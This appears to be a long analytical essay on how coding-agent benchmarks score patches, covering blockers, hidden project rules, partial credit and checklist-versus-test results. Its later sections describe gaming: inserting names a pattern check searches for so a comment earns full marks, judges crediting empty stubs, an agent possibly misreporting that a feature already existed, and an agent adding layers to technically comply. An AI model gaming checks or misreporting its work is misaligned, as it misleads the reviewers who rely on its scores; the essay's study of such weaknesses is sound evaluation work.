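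Scores rose quickly over the summer. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 53.3% on the hardest 100 tasks of a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 50.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 50.0% for SWE-2, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Cognition makes both SWE-2 and the benchmark, so it is grading its competitors' models as well as its own. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the revised version, says that an agent also scores zero if it looks up internet sources that contain the solution.

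Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced a harder set of tasks with 43% more blockers and the same zeroing rule. These are its results for eight models:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Fall in points | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
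| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

Every score fell, and the gap between the best and worst models grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points. SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth.

Extra blockers alone could lower pass rates and widen the gap between agents. Suppose one agent clears each blocker 95% of the time and another 90%, independently. With five blockers per task, they pass 77% and 59% of tasks. With seven, they pass 70% and 48%, and the gap grows from 18 points to 22. But the table can't separate this effect from those of other changes to the tasks. They now come from more repositories and include security patches, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. The criteria also put more emphasis on thoroughness, such as finding the same bug in a second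 place that the prompt doesn't mention.

### A blocker that no user would notice

The `LOG_WARNING()` task, from the C++ project jsonschema, shows how much can depend on one blocker. The prompt instructs the agent to write a function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the codebase. The function must always print to standard error, whatever the user's `--verbose` setting, and add the prefix `warning:` itself.

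Some warnings run over several lines. One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the new function, as in the first version in this simplified example:

```cpp
// Clears the blocker
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Fails the blocker
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for the standard error stream, so both versions print the same text. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version, and each of those patches scored zero under the zeroing rule.

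Lu and colleagues defend the blocker by arguing that a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` could split these messages. The prompt also asks the agent to encapsulate all warnings, which means keeping the details of how they are printed in one place. An agent that writes half of a warning directly to the stream defeats the purpose of the change, and a developer who later redirects the warnings would have to find and fix every long one.

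However, the prompt requires warnings to go to standard error, so Opus relied on something it had been told would always be true. It also called the function once for each warning, which is a reasonable reading of the instruction. Nothing is broken today, and a reviewer could get the code fixed with one short comment, yet a score of zero rates this patch the same as one that doesn't compile.

The criterion seems sound, because the fault is real and a good engineer would avoid it. Whether it should be a blocker depends on what the score is for. If a blocker is anything the maintainer would want changed before merging, even a fault that takes a minute to fix can qualify, and the score then measures how often a patch is acceptable without revision. A team that reviews every patch would care more about how much work remains, so a non-blocker with a fairly high weight would be more informative.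 If it held 10% of the task's weight, a patch with no other faults would score 90% instead of zero.

### Which items belong in the denominator

Every scoring rule requires a decision about which items apply. Sometimes that depends on the task, so SymPy's procedure for retiring old features doesn't apply to a bug fix. It can also depend on what the agent does. For example, an item about commit messages applies only if the agent makes a commit.

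Ding and colleagues leave an item out when the agent never did what triggers it, and divide by the number of items that remain. This is fair to an agent that had no reason to make a commit, but it also lets an agent face fewer rules by attempting less. Suppose one agent adds a feature with tests and a documentation page, triggers ten items and passes eight. Another makes a minimal edit, triggers four items and passes all four. The second agent scores 100% and the first 80%, although the first honoured twice as many decisions. Under the all-or-nothing rule, only the minimal edit passes.

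DCBench's TASK-003 is the extreme case, because the baseline changed nothing. DCBench gives the baseline 0 of 5 points. If the task's two items applied only to code the agent had written, neither would apply, and leaving out the task would raise the pooled score from 19/41 to 19/36, or 53%. The formula for perfect tasks in *OctoBench*, applied literally, would even count TASK-003 as perfect, because a task with no applicable items has no failed items. The baseline would then have three perfect tasks instead of two.

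Ding and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks like theirs need to be more robust against agents that avoid triggering rules. A builder can prevent much of this by deciding before the first run which actions each task requires. TASK-003 asks for pagination on the users endpoint, so the pagination rule should apply whatever the agent does. The dark-mode task doesn't require an environment setting, so the rule about the settings package should apply only if the agent adds one. For the remaining conditional items, the builder can publish how many each agent triggered and compare agents on the items that both triggered.

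Most models in *OctoBench* had a lower rate of perfect tasks as the number of turns increased, which Ding and colleagues attribute to fatigue as the context fills up. But a longer session gives an agent more chances to trigger a conditional rule or break one that holds throughout, so the rate could fall even if the agent were just as reliable at every step.

### Partial credit

The formulas allow partial credit on a task but score each item as pass or fail. Real patches sometimes meet only half of an item. The baseline's search endpoint validated input but didn't use `withAuth`, and its bulk delete logged with the wrong function. Dillon and Varanasi gave it no points for either item.

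Half credit for the search item would raise the baseline's pooled score from 46% to 50%, and half credit for both items would raise it to 54%. These two judgement calls would change the score by more than most of the reweightings in the sensitivity check. If the builder makes them after seeing the patches, knowing which agent wrote each patch can influence the result, even unintentionally.

The simplest solution is to split a compound item before the first run. Validation and `withAuth` could be separate items worth 1 and 2 points, since an endpoint can have either without the other and each gives some protection. Ding and colleagues aim for items that each contain one requirement, and when they audited the finished checklists, they found that combining several in one item was one of the recurring faults. Splitting an item doesn't affect the all-or-nothing pass, because the agent still has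 to meet both parts, and the task's total stays the same if the two new weights add up to the original.

Some items can be partly met. For example, an agent that logs with the wrong function leaves a record, but the record doesn't fit the compliance report. For an item like this, the builder can write down in advance what earns full, half or no credit, with an example of each. Alternatively, the builder can set a passing mark beforehand and let the judge grade on a scale, as Lu and colleagues do for criteria that an LLM reviews.

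The rule should also cover blockers. A half-met blocker should normally count as failed, even if the same item earns half its points in the weighted score. If half credit cleared a blocker, the baseline's search patch would score 3.5 of 7 points after zeroing instead of zero, and the baseline's overall score with zeroing would rise from 31% to 37.5%. The search endpoint would still lack the `withAuth` check, which is the kind of fault a blocker is meant to stop.

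## Scoring decisions the agent could not have known

The prompt for that search endpoint doesn't mention `withAuth`, but an agent could have inferred the rule from existing routes that use the function. DCBench also has a rule that new features go behind a flag, but according to Dillon and Varanasi, this team convention left no clues in the code. It is a hidden decision, meaning that neither the task description nor anything in the repository states or shows it. The baseline built a notification preferences page without a flag and lost 2 points.

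### The case for and against

Reviewers on real teams apply decisions to newcomers' work that the newcomers could not have known about. If a team wants to be able to switch a page off, a page without a feature flag is a problem whether or not the agent knew it needed one. A score that leaves out such decisions will overstate how much of an agent's work the team could merge.

Breaking a rule that nobody stated is evidence that the agent lacked information, not that it lacked skill or refused to obey. An excellent engineer with the same prompt and repository would probably break the same rule. An agent passes a checklist item based on an unstated rule when its usual habit happens to match the team's choice, so the pass rate on these items depends on how unusual the team's choices are.

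The comparison with a new colleague also has limits, because a benchmark agent usually gets one attempt and has nobody to ask. A newcomer can ask someone before starting, and if they forget the flag, they get a review comment and can remember it next time.

Both sides can be right, because people use the score for different purposes. A team estimating how many patches its reviewers would send back should count hidden decisions. Someone choosing between two models should leave them out, because neither model has the information, so any difference is mostly luck. Someone testing a tool that supplies recorded decisions needs hidden items, because that is where the tool can add the most, but the baseline is then almost certain to fail them. Dillon and Varanasi accept much of this. They write that their benchmark "measures information access rather than agent capability" and call the evaluation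 partly circular because it scores the same decisions that Brief retrieves.

Students make a similar complaint about trick questions. In *An Empirical Study on the Nature of Trick Test Questions* (1993), Dennis Roberts collected definitions of trick questions and found seven recurring elements, including an intention to mislead, trivial content and more than one correct answer. Students rated the intention and the multiple answers as most important. But when Roberts asked them to sort statistics questions into trick and ordinary ones, they did only slightly better than chance. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) includes a guideline to avoid trick items.

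The feature-flag item resembles a question with more than one correct answer, because a page with or without a flag satisfies everything the agent was told. The old `CalendarRange` import in TASK-001 is closer to a deliberately misleading question, but it seems fair because real repositories contain outdated code and the dashboard gave the agent evidence for the right choice. Roberts's sorting result is also a warning to benchmark builders, who may be no better than students at recognising an unfair item by instinct.

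### What the baseline found in the code

Dillon and Varanasi label each decision as visible in the code, partly visible or not visible. These are the baseline's results for the 18 scored items:

| Visible in the code? | Items passed | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 of 10 | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Partly | 2 of 6 | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| No | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| **All items** | **9 of 18** | **19 of 41 (46%)** |

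The baseline missed both decisions marked as not visible, the feature flag and the package for environment settings. It complied fully with only five of the eight decisions marked visible, although the paper's abstract reports 100% compliance on visible decisions. It missed each of the other three at least once, for different reasons. In TASK-003 it changed nothing, in TASK-006 it wrote no tests to put beside the code, and in TASK-009 the scorers couldn't tell whether it had used Drizzle properly.

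An agent that followed every visible and partly visible decision but missed the two hidden ones would score 36 of 41 points, or 88%. Hidden decisions therefore explain only a small part of why the baseline scored just 46%. It lost 22 points, 12 of them on the two partly visible decisions, audit logging and `withAuth`.

Whether an agent could have found those two rules depends on the task. The baseline used `withAuth` correctly when it added rate limiting to existing routes, which already followed the pattern, but left it out when it wrote a new search endpoint. A builder should label the visibility of each item separately, because one label for the whole decision hides this difference.

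The label for the environment-settings package is also uncertain. Dillon and Varanasi's table marks it as not visible, but elsewhere they describe it as invisible in a "quick codebase scan", which suggests that a longer search might have found it. The baseline had a limit of five minutes per task. If the package could be found, the only hidden decision in the benchmark is the feature flag, worth 2 points.

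### Whether the rule applied to the task

An agent can also lose points on a rule that didn't apply to what it built. In TASK-006, the baseline saved the user's theme in the browser's local storage and lost 3 of the task's 4 points for not using the environment-settings package. As the prompt asked, its 41 lines added a toggle, kept the preference between sessions and read it when the application started.

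The agent with Brief wrote 368 lines across 12 files. It saved the theme in the database, added an API endpoint and defined an environment setting with the required package. Dillon and Varanasi defend this design by arguing that local storage can make the page flash in the wrong theme. The flash can occur because the server prepares the page before the browser can supply the stored choice.

The flash is a real fault, but the environment-settings rule doesn't address it. The application could save the theme in a cookie, which the browser sends with each request, so the server could use the right theme without any new setting. An environment setting normally has one value for a whole deployment, so it can't hold each user's preference. The item rewards an agent for adding something that makes the rule apply. A better item would require the page to load in the chosen theme without a flash, which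 a browser test could check.

The task's remaining point is for putting tests beside the code. The paper labels this decision only "test co-location", so it is unclear whether it also requires tests for new features. If it does, the baseline's failure is fair. If it only covers where tests go, all four of the task's points depended on rules that didn't apply to the baseline's patch.

TASK-008 raises the same question, because the recorded audit-log rule covers exports but the task deletes records. In the other setup, Brief intervened during the task to explain why `createAuditEntry`, the function the baseline chose, doesn't suit the compliance report.

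A reviewer who knew about the report could reasonably ask for `withAuditLog()` instead, but the baseline loses points for missing an extension of the rule. The team could fix this by rewriting the decision to cover deletions. The builder could also split the item into 1 point for logging the deletion at all, as requested in the prompt, and 2 for using the right function, which would give the baseline 20 of 41 points, or 49%.

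Builders can catch such cases by giving the recorded decision and the task to two people who haven't seen any patches. If they disagree about whether the rule applies, the builder should rewrite the rule or drop the item.

### Tests that demand unstated behaviour

Test-based benchmarks also contain hidden requirements, usually by accident. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 35.5% had tests that enforced particular implementation details, like the function name `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention.

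One of these tasks comes from a SymPy pull request that fixed three problems in the function `nthroot_mod`. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed the tests for the other two.

When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it counted a prompt as underspecified only if the tests enforced something "not reasonably inferable". The auditors therefore had to distinguish between gaps an agent could fill by reading nearby code and information that was actually missing. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and investigator agents with access to the repositories studied them. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view from the description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis.

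The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while the agent-assisted review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200. The two reviews also disagreed on some of the reasons. These figures cover every kind of fault, but they suggest that a builder shouldn't rely on one person's opinion of what an agent could have inferred.

Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, also audited SWE-Bench Pro's tests and reported 8% false passes and 25% false fails. Unstated requirements are only one possible cause of those false fails. DeepSWE's tests cover behaviour that the prompt describes, and Datacurve says they accept any correct solution regardless of its internal names or structure. This approach is fairer to agents, but it rules out checklist items such as which date picker to use, because a patch can behave correctly whichever one it uses.

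The name `get_annotation` differs from a real hidden decision because the pylint maintainers might well have accepted another name. Failing that test is therefore poor evidence that they would have rejected the patch. A team that requires feature flags, however, would send back a page without one. The flag item can therefore help predict whether a team would merge a patch, even though it tests skill just as unfairly.

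Unstated requirements can also favor models that remember the project from training. One Django task has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. A model with the same coding ability but no memory of that release would be at a disadvantage. DCBench's repository is now public, so newer models may have trained on it too.

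### What happens when agents get the rules

To test whether missing information is the whole problem, Truong and colleagues examined in SWE-CC whether agents that had the rules followed them. They tested four models, each in two agent frameworks, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands.

When the agents had only the web addresses of the policy documents, they tried to open one in 28.9% of runs and obtained policy text in only 12.6%. Many attempts failed because the framework cut off long output or the agent mishandled the response. How often agents tried varied widely by model. In OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2.8%.

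The agents still followed 55.7% of the applicable rules in mini-SWE-agent and 58.2% in OpenHands. Since they rarely obtained the documents, most of this compliance must have come from general habits, imitation of nearby code, or memory of these well-known projects. An agent can therefore score fairly high on findable rules even when it hardly looks for them.

When the agents had all of a project's rules in one local file, they opened it in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose to 64.4% and 67.0%. That removed roughly a fifth of the violations. The share of bugs the agents fixed fell by less than one percentage point on average.

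These are the OpenHands results by type of rule:

| Type of rule | Rules at a web address | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull request and release details | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
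| Specialised changes | 72.8% | 69.3% |

Compliance with commit conventions improved most, perhaps because they are usually short and apply at one specific moment. Compliance with style rules was already high, so it had little room to improve. Even when agents had the rules, they still most often broke those about AI-assisted work, such as disclosing the use of AI.

The local file is an imperfect test of whether agents follow rules, because most of its rules don't apply to a given run and the agent has to notice which ones do. Some of the remaining violations may also be errors in the checks. But agents still broke a third of the applicable rules, and these two problems are unlikely to explain all of those violations. In SWE-Gate, agents had only one added constraint to remember, and about a third of the working repairs broke it.

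### Scoring only what the prompt states

The simplest way to avoid hidden decisions is to put every scored rule in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues do this in ANCHOR, which has 358 tasks and 2,836 constraints, about eight per task. A typical constraint limits which directories the agent may change or requires it to run a test before the fix.

An LLM writes the constraints, and another step combines them with the task into an instruction like one a developer might write. Constraints can disappear or change during that step, so the prompt that generates the checklist requires comparing each one with the final instruction. A constraint that survived intact becomes an item. If the instruction softens a constraint, the item follows the softer version. The checklist leaves out any constraint that disappeared and records the omission.

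Under this procedure, DCBench's TASK-008 could score whether the agent logged the deletion, but not which function it used. TASK-001 would have no audit item unless the builder added the rule to the prompt.

A stated constraint can still be unreasonable, so Zhu and colleagues had five engineers audit the constraints in 50 tasks. The engineers rated 94% as feasible, 94% as consistent with the repository and 96% as realistic. They judged each constraint separately, so the audit doesn't establish that an agent could satisfy every combination.

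The best setup tested, Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding tool called Cline, followed 70.1% of the individual constraints and passed every item in 19.0% of tasks. The second figure is somewhat too low because some instructions contain two conflicting constraints and specify which takes priority. An agent that correctly follows the higher-priority constraint still fails the item for the other one.

An LLM also sorted failures from seven of the models by likely cause, guessing from the constraint and the judge's explanation. It attributed 38.2% to constraints the agent hadn't noticed and 21.9% to ones the agent had given too little priority. All these constraints were in the instruction, so the builder can fairly count the misses against the agent.

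The coding tool also affected how many constraints the model followed. GPT-5.4-Mini followed 60.1% of them in OpenCode and 32.4% in Cline, so a score on stated rules reflects both the model and the tool.

If the prompt states every project decision, the benchmark no longer tests whether the agent looks for a team's rules. Many developers would like an agent to look for them without being given a list of eight constraints in every prompt.

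### Letting the agent ask

An agent can also learn an unstated requirement by asking about it. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a short, vague request for a whole software project and lets them ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The requests average 276 tokens, compared with 6,764 for the full specifications behind them. The benchmark has 480 tasks and scores the finished programs with functional tests.

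The simulated user is a language model with a set of prepared answers. Each answer is linked to one missing requirement, so the log shows which missing requirements each agent discovered. The simulated user can't invent requirements and has no access to the original code or the hidden tests. If a question doesn't match any prepared answer, the agent gets a standard reply.

Recording discovery separately from test results is useful because the two didn't closely track each other. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 recovered 73.7% of the missing requirements and passed 37.2% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered fewer requirements, 69.6%, but passed slightly more tests, 38.2%.

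On a subset of 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues gave agents all the prepared answers at the start, so the agents didn't have to ask anything. Four of the six models still did worse than with the full specification. The answers came as separate fragments, and the agents seem to have had trouble combining them into a working design.

Allowing more questions didn't always help either. With limits of 8, 16 and 24 questions, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9%, 37.4% and 34.4% of the tests. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues put example test files in the model's workspace, although it could already get the same examples by asking. Its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it recovered slightly fewer of the missing requirements. An example that an agent can run may be more useful than the same information in a conversation.

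ICAE-Bench scores how programs behave, so its results may not apply to rules about code style or components. But DCBench could use the same method, with a simulated product manager who knows the 15 recorded decisions. A builder could then score whether the agent asked about logging exports and whether it followed the answer.

The feature flag would be a harder case, because an agent with no reason to suspect the rule exists wouldn't ask about it by name. The simulated manager should therefore also respond to broad questions that a new employee could ask on their first day, such as whether the team has any rules for releasing new pages.

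### Reporting three scores

Even without a simulated manager, a builder can report separate scores for stated, findable and hidden decisions. Stated decisions are in the prompt, findable ones are in the repository or in documents the agent can open, and hidden ones are in none of these places. The stated score measures whether the agent follows instructions. The findable score also depends on how well it searches and infers. The hidden score mostly measures how often the agent's habits match the team's choices.

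To sort the items, the builder can give several engineers the prompt and the repository, without the recorded decisions, and ask them to list the rules they think apply. A rule that isn't in the prompt counts as findable if most of them name it and as hidden if none do. Rules that only some engineers name need their own category, like DCBench's partly visible group. The engineers should have the same files as the agent and a realistic time limit, because a rule that takes two hours to find is effectively hidden from an agent that has five minutes.

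A builder who can afford more runs can test the same decision in all three conditions. For the audit-log rule, one version of TASK-001 would have the rule in the prompt, another would have it in a contributor guide, and a third would leave it out. Let S, F and H be the pass rates when the rule is stated, findable and hidden. If agents that find the rule follow it as often as agents that get it in the prompt, and the others pass at the hidden rate, then:

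share of runs in which the agent found the rule = (F − H) / (S − H)

Suppose the agent passes 90% of the time with the rule in the prompt, 40% with it in the guide and 10% without it. The formula gives 30/80, so the agent found the rule in about 38% of runs. The builder can check the logs to see how often the agent opened the guide. If it did so in 80% of runs, it probably overlooked the rule or didn't act on it in many of them, and making the guide easier to find would do little to improve the score.

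## When a high checklist score and a good patch come apart

An agent can find the audit-log rule, follow it, and still export the wrong customers. Depending on whether the CSV file is right and whether the agent honours the three scored decisions, TASK-001 can produce four kinds of patch:

| | Honours the decisions | Breaks the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | Logged export with the right rows: 6 of 6 | Unlogged export with the right rows: 0 of 6 |
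| **Broken** | Logged export with the wrong rows: 6 of 6 | Unlogged export with the wrong rows: 0 of 6 |

The checklist gives the same score to both patches in a column, so it can't distinguish a working export from a broken one. A functional test gives the same result to both patches in a row, so you need both measures to distinguish all four patches.

DCBench provides little evidence about which row its patches belong in. According to Dillon and Varanasi, every patch from both setups passed the automatic style and type checks. The only functional tests were those the agents wrote. The agent with Brief wrote 838 tests. The baseline wrote none, so the 0% pass rate the paper records for it isn't evidence that its code failed.

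The human reviewer also judged 2 of the baseline's 8 patches and all 8 from the setup with Brief ready to merge without changes. These judgments may largely repeat the checklist results, because the reviewer had just marked the same patches against the checklist's patterns, and the baseline had perfect checklist scores on exactly two tasks.

### Tests and design decisions on the same patches

SWE-Shield, which Yu and colleagues built from code review, measures every patch against both functional tests and design constraints. Its 495 issues come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, so they already had functional tests. Yu and colleagues matched the issues with 1,787 design constraints, an average of 3.6 per issue. The Verified part covers 236 issues from Django and SymPy, where the average fix changes 13 lines. The Pro part covers 259 issues from four other projects, where the average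 fix changes 198 lines.

An LLM found the constraints by reading review comments six at a time, extracting the design suggestions and grouping similar ones from different reviews. Each constraint describes a design problem, one or more accepted solutions, and when each solution applies. In one Django example, a function that locks files should catch only `BlockingIOError`, but an agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a much broader class that includes unrelated faults. Two experienced developers checked 374 of the constraints and judged 90.4% valid.

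Three LLMs then judged whether each patch satisfied or violated each constraint, or whether the constraint didn't apply. A verdict of satisfied or violated needed two votes. At least two models agreed in 95% of cases, but models can make the same mistake, so two developers also judged a sample of 318 patches. They matched the LLM verdicts 80.8% of the time. The paper also gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The raw percentage is the safer figure, because 80.8% agreement on three possible labels can't give a kappa much above 0.7.

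Yu and colleagues tested seven combinations of agent and model:

| Part | Agent and model | Passes the tests | Satisfies every applicable constraint | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 25.6% |
| Verified | Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 30.0% |
| Verified | Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 34.6% |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 4.7% |
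| Pro | SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 18.2% | 40.7% | 7.5% |
| Pro | SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.4% | 39.1% | 13.8% |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 50.2% | 22.5% |

(The highest pass rate is 76% in the paper's text, but the parts of its table add up to 77%.) Some of the remaining patches broke no constraint, because in 13% to 24% of cases none applied to what the agent had written. Between 36% and 43% of patches broke at least one.

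A ranking by design alone would mislead anyone who wanted working code. On the Pro part, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second of the four models for design, but it passed the tests less than half as often as GPT-5.

Yu and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how closely passing the tests was related to respecting the project's design. Cramér's V runs from 0, when two classifications are unrelated, to 1, when one determines the other. The highest value among the seven setups was 0.12, and none was statistically significant at the 5% level. Yu and colleagues conclude that passing the tests is almost no help in predicting whether a patch respects the project's design.

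"Weak" may be a better description than "negligible", for several reasons. V has no sign, so it doesn't show that passing patches satisfied the constraints more often than failing ones in six of the seven setups. On the Verified part, 41% of passing patches satisfied every applicable constraint, compared with 31% of failing patches. The paper's text also excludes patches to which no constraint applied, but its table yields the seven published values when those patches are counted as violations.

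Errors in either measure also tend to make a real relation between them look weaker. The LLM verdicts differed from the developers' about a fifth of the time. The tests can be too strict, as OpenAI found, so some of the patches counted as broken probably work.

Even with these corrections, the relation would be far too weak for one measure to replace the other. On the Pro part, 45% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that satisfied every applicable constraint passed the tests, compared with 43% of all its patches.

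A builder who publishes the two percentages should also publish the share of tasks on which an agent both passes the tests and honours every decision, as Yu and colleagues do. Readers can't work out that share from the other two figures. If an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks and honours every decision on 50%, it could do both on anywhere from 10% to 50% of tasks.

In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues gave the agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell for every model but stayed above 30%. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 passed slightly more tests after revising, while the other models passed fewer. An evaluation that measured only design would have counted the revisions as an improvement for every model.

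SWE-Shield doesn't include a comparable rate for human patches. Yu and colleagues noticed that some merged fixes also break relevant constraints, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean maintainers would have rejected the patch.

### What reviewers found in patches that passed

In METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, judging each as a whole, and none could be merged without further work.

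Four of those 15 passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or faulty documentation, and three had formatting or type errors. One also had a fault in its core function that the tests missed. The researchers estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the average time the original developers needed for the whole task. The sample is tiny and the repair times are rough guesses, but a checklist of written project rules could catch most of the faults.

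METR's much larger 2026 study of maintainers covered 95 issues from three SWE-bench Verified projects and five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. After METR adjusted for how often they accepted human patches, the merge rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

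Maintainers rejected some of these patches because the core function failed, so passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a patch belongs in the table's "works" row. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check of that assumption, maintainers accepted such a patch for only one of 27 issues.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what they can do. Newer models may also do better. Both studies show that tests miss much of what reviewers care about, but neither scored the patches against a checklist, so they don't show whether a checklist score would predict a merge better than tests do.

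### Following the structure and breaking the code

Rules can also make code harder to get right. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to build the same web service under increasingly detailed structural requirements. The service always had the same 19 operations and was tested with the same 291 assertions. The loosest instructions specified only the web framework. The strictest also required a layered architecture, a particular database and an object-relational mapper (a library that lets a program handle database records as ordinary objects).

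Among the eight setups that did reasonably well on the loosest version, the average share of assertions passed fell from 78% to 49%. Any run that broke a structural requirement scored zero, but without this penalty the average drop would still have been 28 points instead of 30.

An LLM also sorted one model's 194 failed runs by their main cause. It attributed 71% to errors in the program's logic and 1% to broken structural requirements. Most of these failures therefore belong in the bottom-left cell of the table, where the agent follows the decisions but the code doesn't work. Most of these runs would have scored high on a checklist of the structural requirements alone.

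The fall depends on which rules are imposed as well as how many. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered the share of passed assertions by 19 points on average, and requiring the simpler SQLite lowered it by 14. The object-relational mappers made almost no difference. A database adds work that can go wrong, so part of the fall comes from the task being harder. The layered architecture is better evidence that following a purely structural rule makes code less likely to pass, because it lowered the pass rate by 9 points without changing what the service had to do.

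SWE-Gate's agents passed more functional tests when they weren't told about the extra constraint, but giving SWE-CC's agents the project rules reduced the share of bugs they fixed by less than one percentage point. Anyone testing a tool that supplies decisions should run functional tests with and without the tool, because compliance could rise while the code gets worse.

### An agent that changed nothing

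In DCBench's TASK-003, the checklist may have penalised a correct answer. The task was to add pagination to a users endpoint that, according to the prompt, returned all users at once. The baseline agent changed nothing and reported that the endpoint "already has full cursor-based pagination implemented". Because the checks look for patterns in added lines, the agent would have scored 0 of 5 whether or not its report was true.

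Dillon and Varanasi treat the report as false. The wording of the prompt supports them, but the paper doesn't reproduce the endpoint's original code. The other setup's patch is also inconclusive, because its 275 added lines implement a specification with 20 acceptance criteria, which the agent would have had to meet even if some pagination already existed. The starting version of the endpoint's file, which is in the public repository, would show whether the report is true.

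The fair score depends on what that file contains:

| The endpoint at the start | Right response | Fair score for no changes | Score from added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns all users at once | Add pagination | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Has cursor pagination, but no input validation | Add validation | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Has pagination, validation and `withAuth` | Change nothing and say so | None, because the task is invalid | 0 of 5 |

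Another problem with the 3-point item for validation and `withAuth` is that it could fail a good patch if the check requires `withAuth` in an added line. During TASK-012, the baseline found `withAuth` in existing routes, which may include the users endpoint, since that task covers it. If the endpoint already used `withAuth`, an agent solving TASK-003 had no reason to add it.

A functional test would avoid this by examining the finished application. It could create five users, request them two at a time, follow each cursor, and confirm that every user appears exactly once. The builder should run it on the untouched repository first. If it passes there, the feature already exists and the task needs replacing.

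A zero score for an empty patch doesn't prove that the requested feature was missing. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, present PACE-Bench, a set of 43 tasks from a large company's software with 750 scored requirements. They submitted unchanged code as one of their test cases, and it earned nothing. But their scoring rules give no credit for existing code, so it would have earned nothing even if the feature had already been there. Each PACE-Bench task also comes from a change the company's developers had already accepted, a safeguard that DCBench's invented tasks lack.

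### Earning points without improving the patch

The easiest way to raise a score is to insert the names a check searches for. The comment that falsely satisfies the `withAuditLog` pattern could also mention `DateRangePicker` and `variant="secondary"`, and earn 6 of 6 on TASK-001. A careful reviewer would reject it, but a team that runs the checks automatically, or trains a model against them, may not have one.

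To test whether a judge would reward structure alone, Liu and colleagues wrote patches containing empty classes and functions with the expected names in the expected places. No requirement got full credit, but three got half credit because the judge rewarded the structure. Even an evaluator designed to resist this trick can therefore give it partial credit.

Good names are also poor evidence of working code even when nobody is cheating. PACE-Bench rates naming separately from function. Its naming scores all fell between 90 and 96 out of 100, while the same models' eight main scores for fulfilling the requirements ranged from 52 to 78. Agents lost many of the requirement points because they wrote components but never connected them to the rest of the application.

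Agents can also gain points by adding code nobody requested, as the agent with Brief did when it added an environment setting in the dark-mode task. Some of its extra work was useful, such as making the toggle usable from a keyboard. But every added line needs review and maintenance, and DCBench's compliance score does not deduct points for unnecessary ones. Dillon and Varanasi had an LLM rate each patch for "scope discipline", but only as a secondary signal. A builder could make it a scored item by listing, before the first run, the parts of the application that the agent has no reason to change.

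An agent can also make a patch worse by obeying an obsolete decision. The essay *Coding agents love decision records* describes an agent that was adding a feature to a project whose records still listed an old storage design as mandatory. The agent kept the old design and built another layer on top so that the new feature would technically comply. A checklist based on those records would give this patch full marks and penalise an agent that removed the outdated code.

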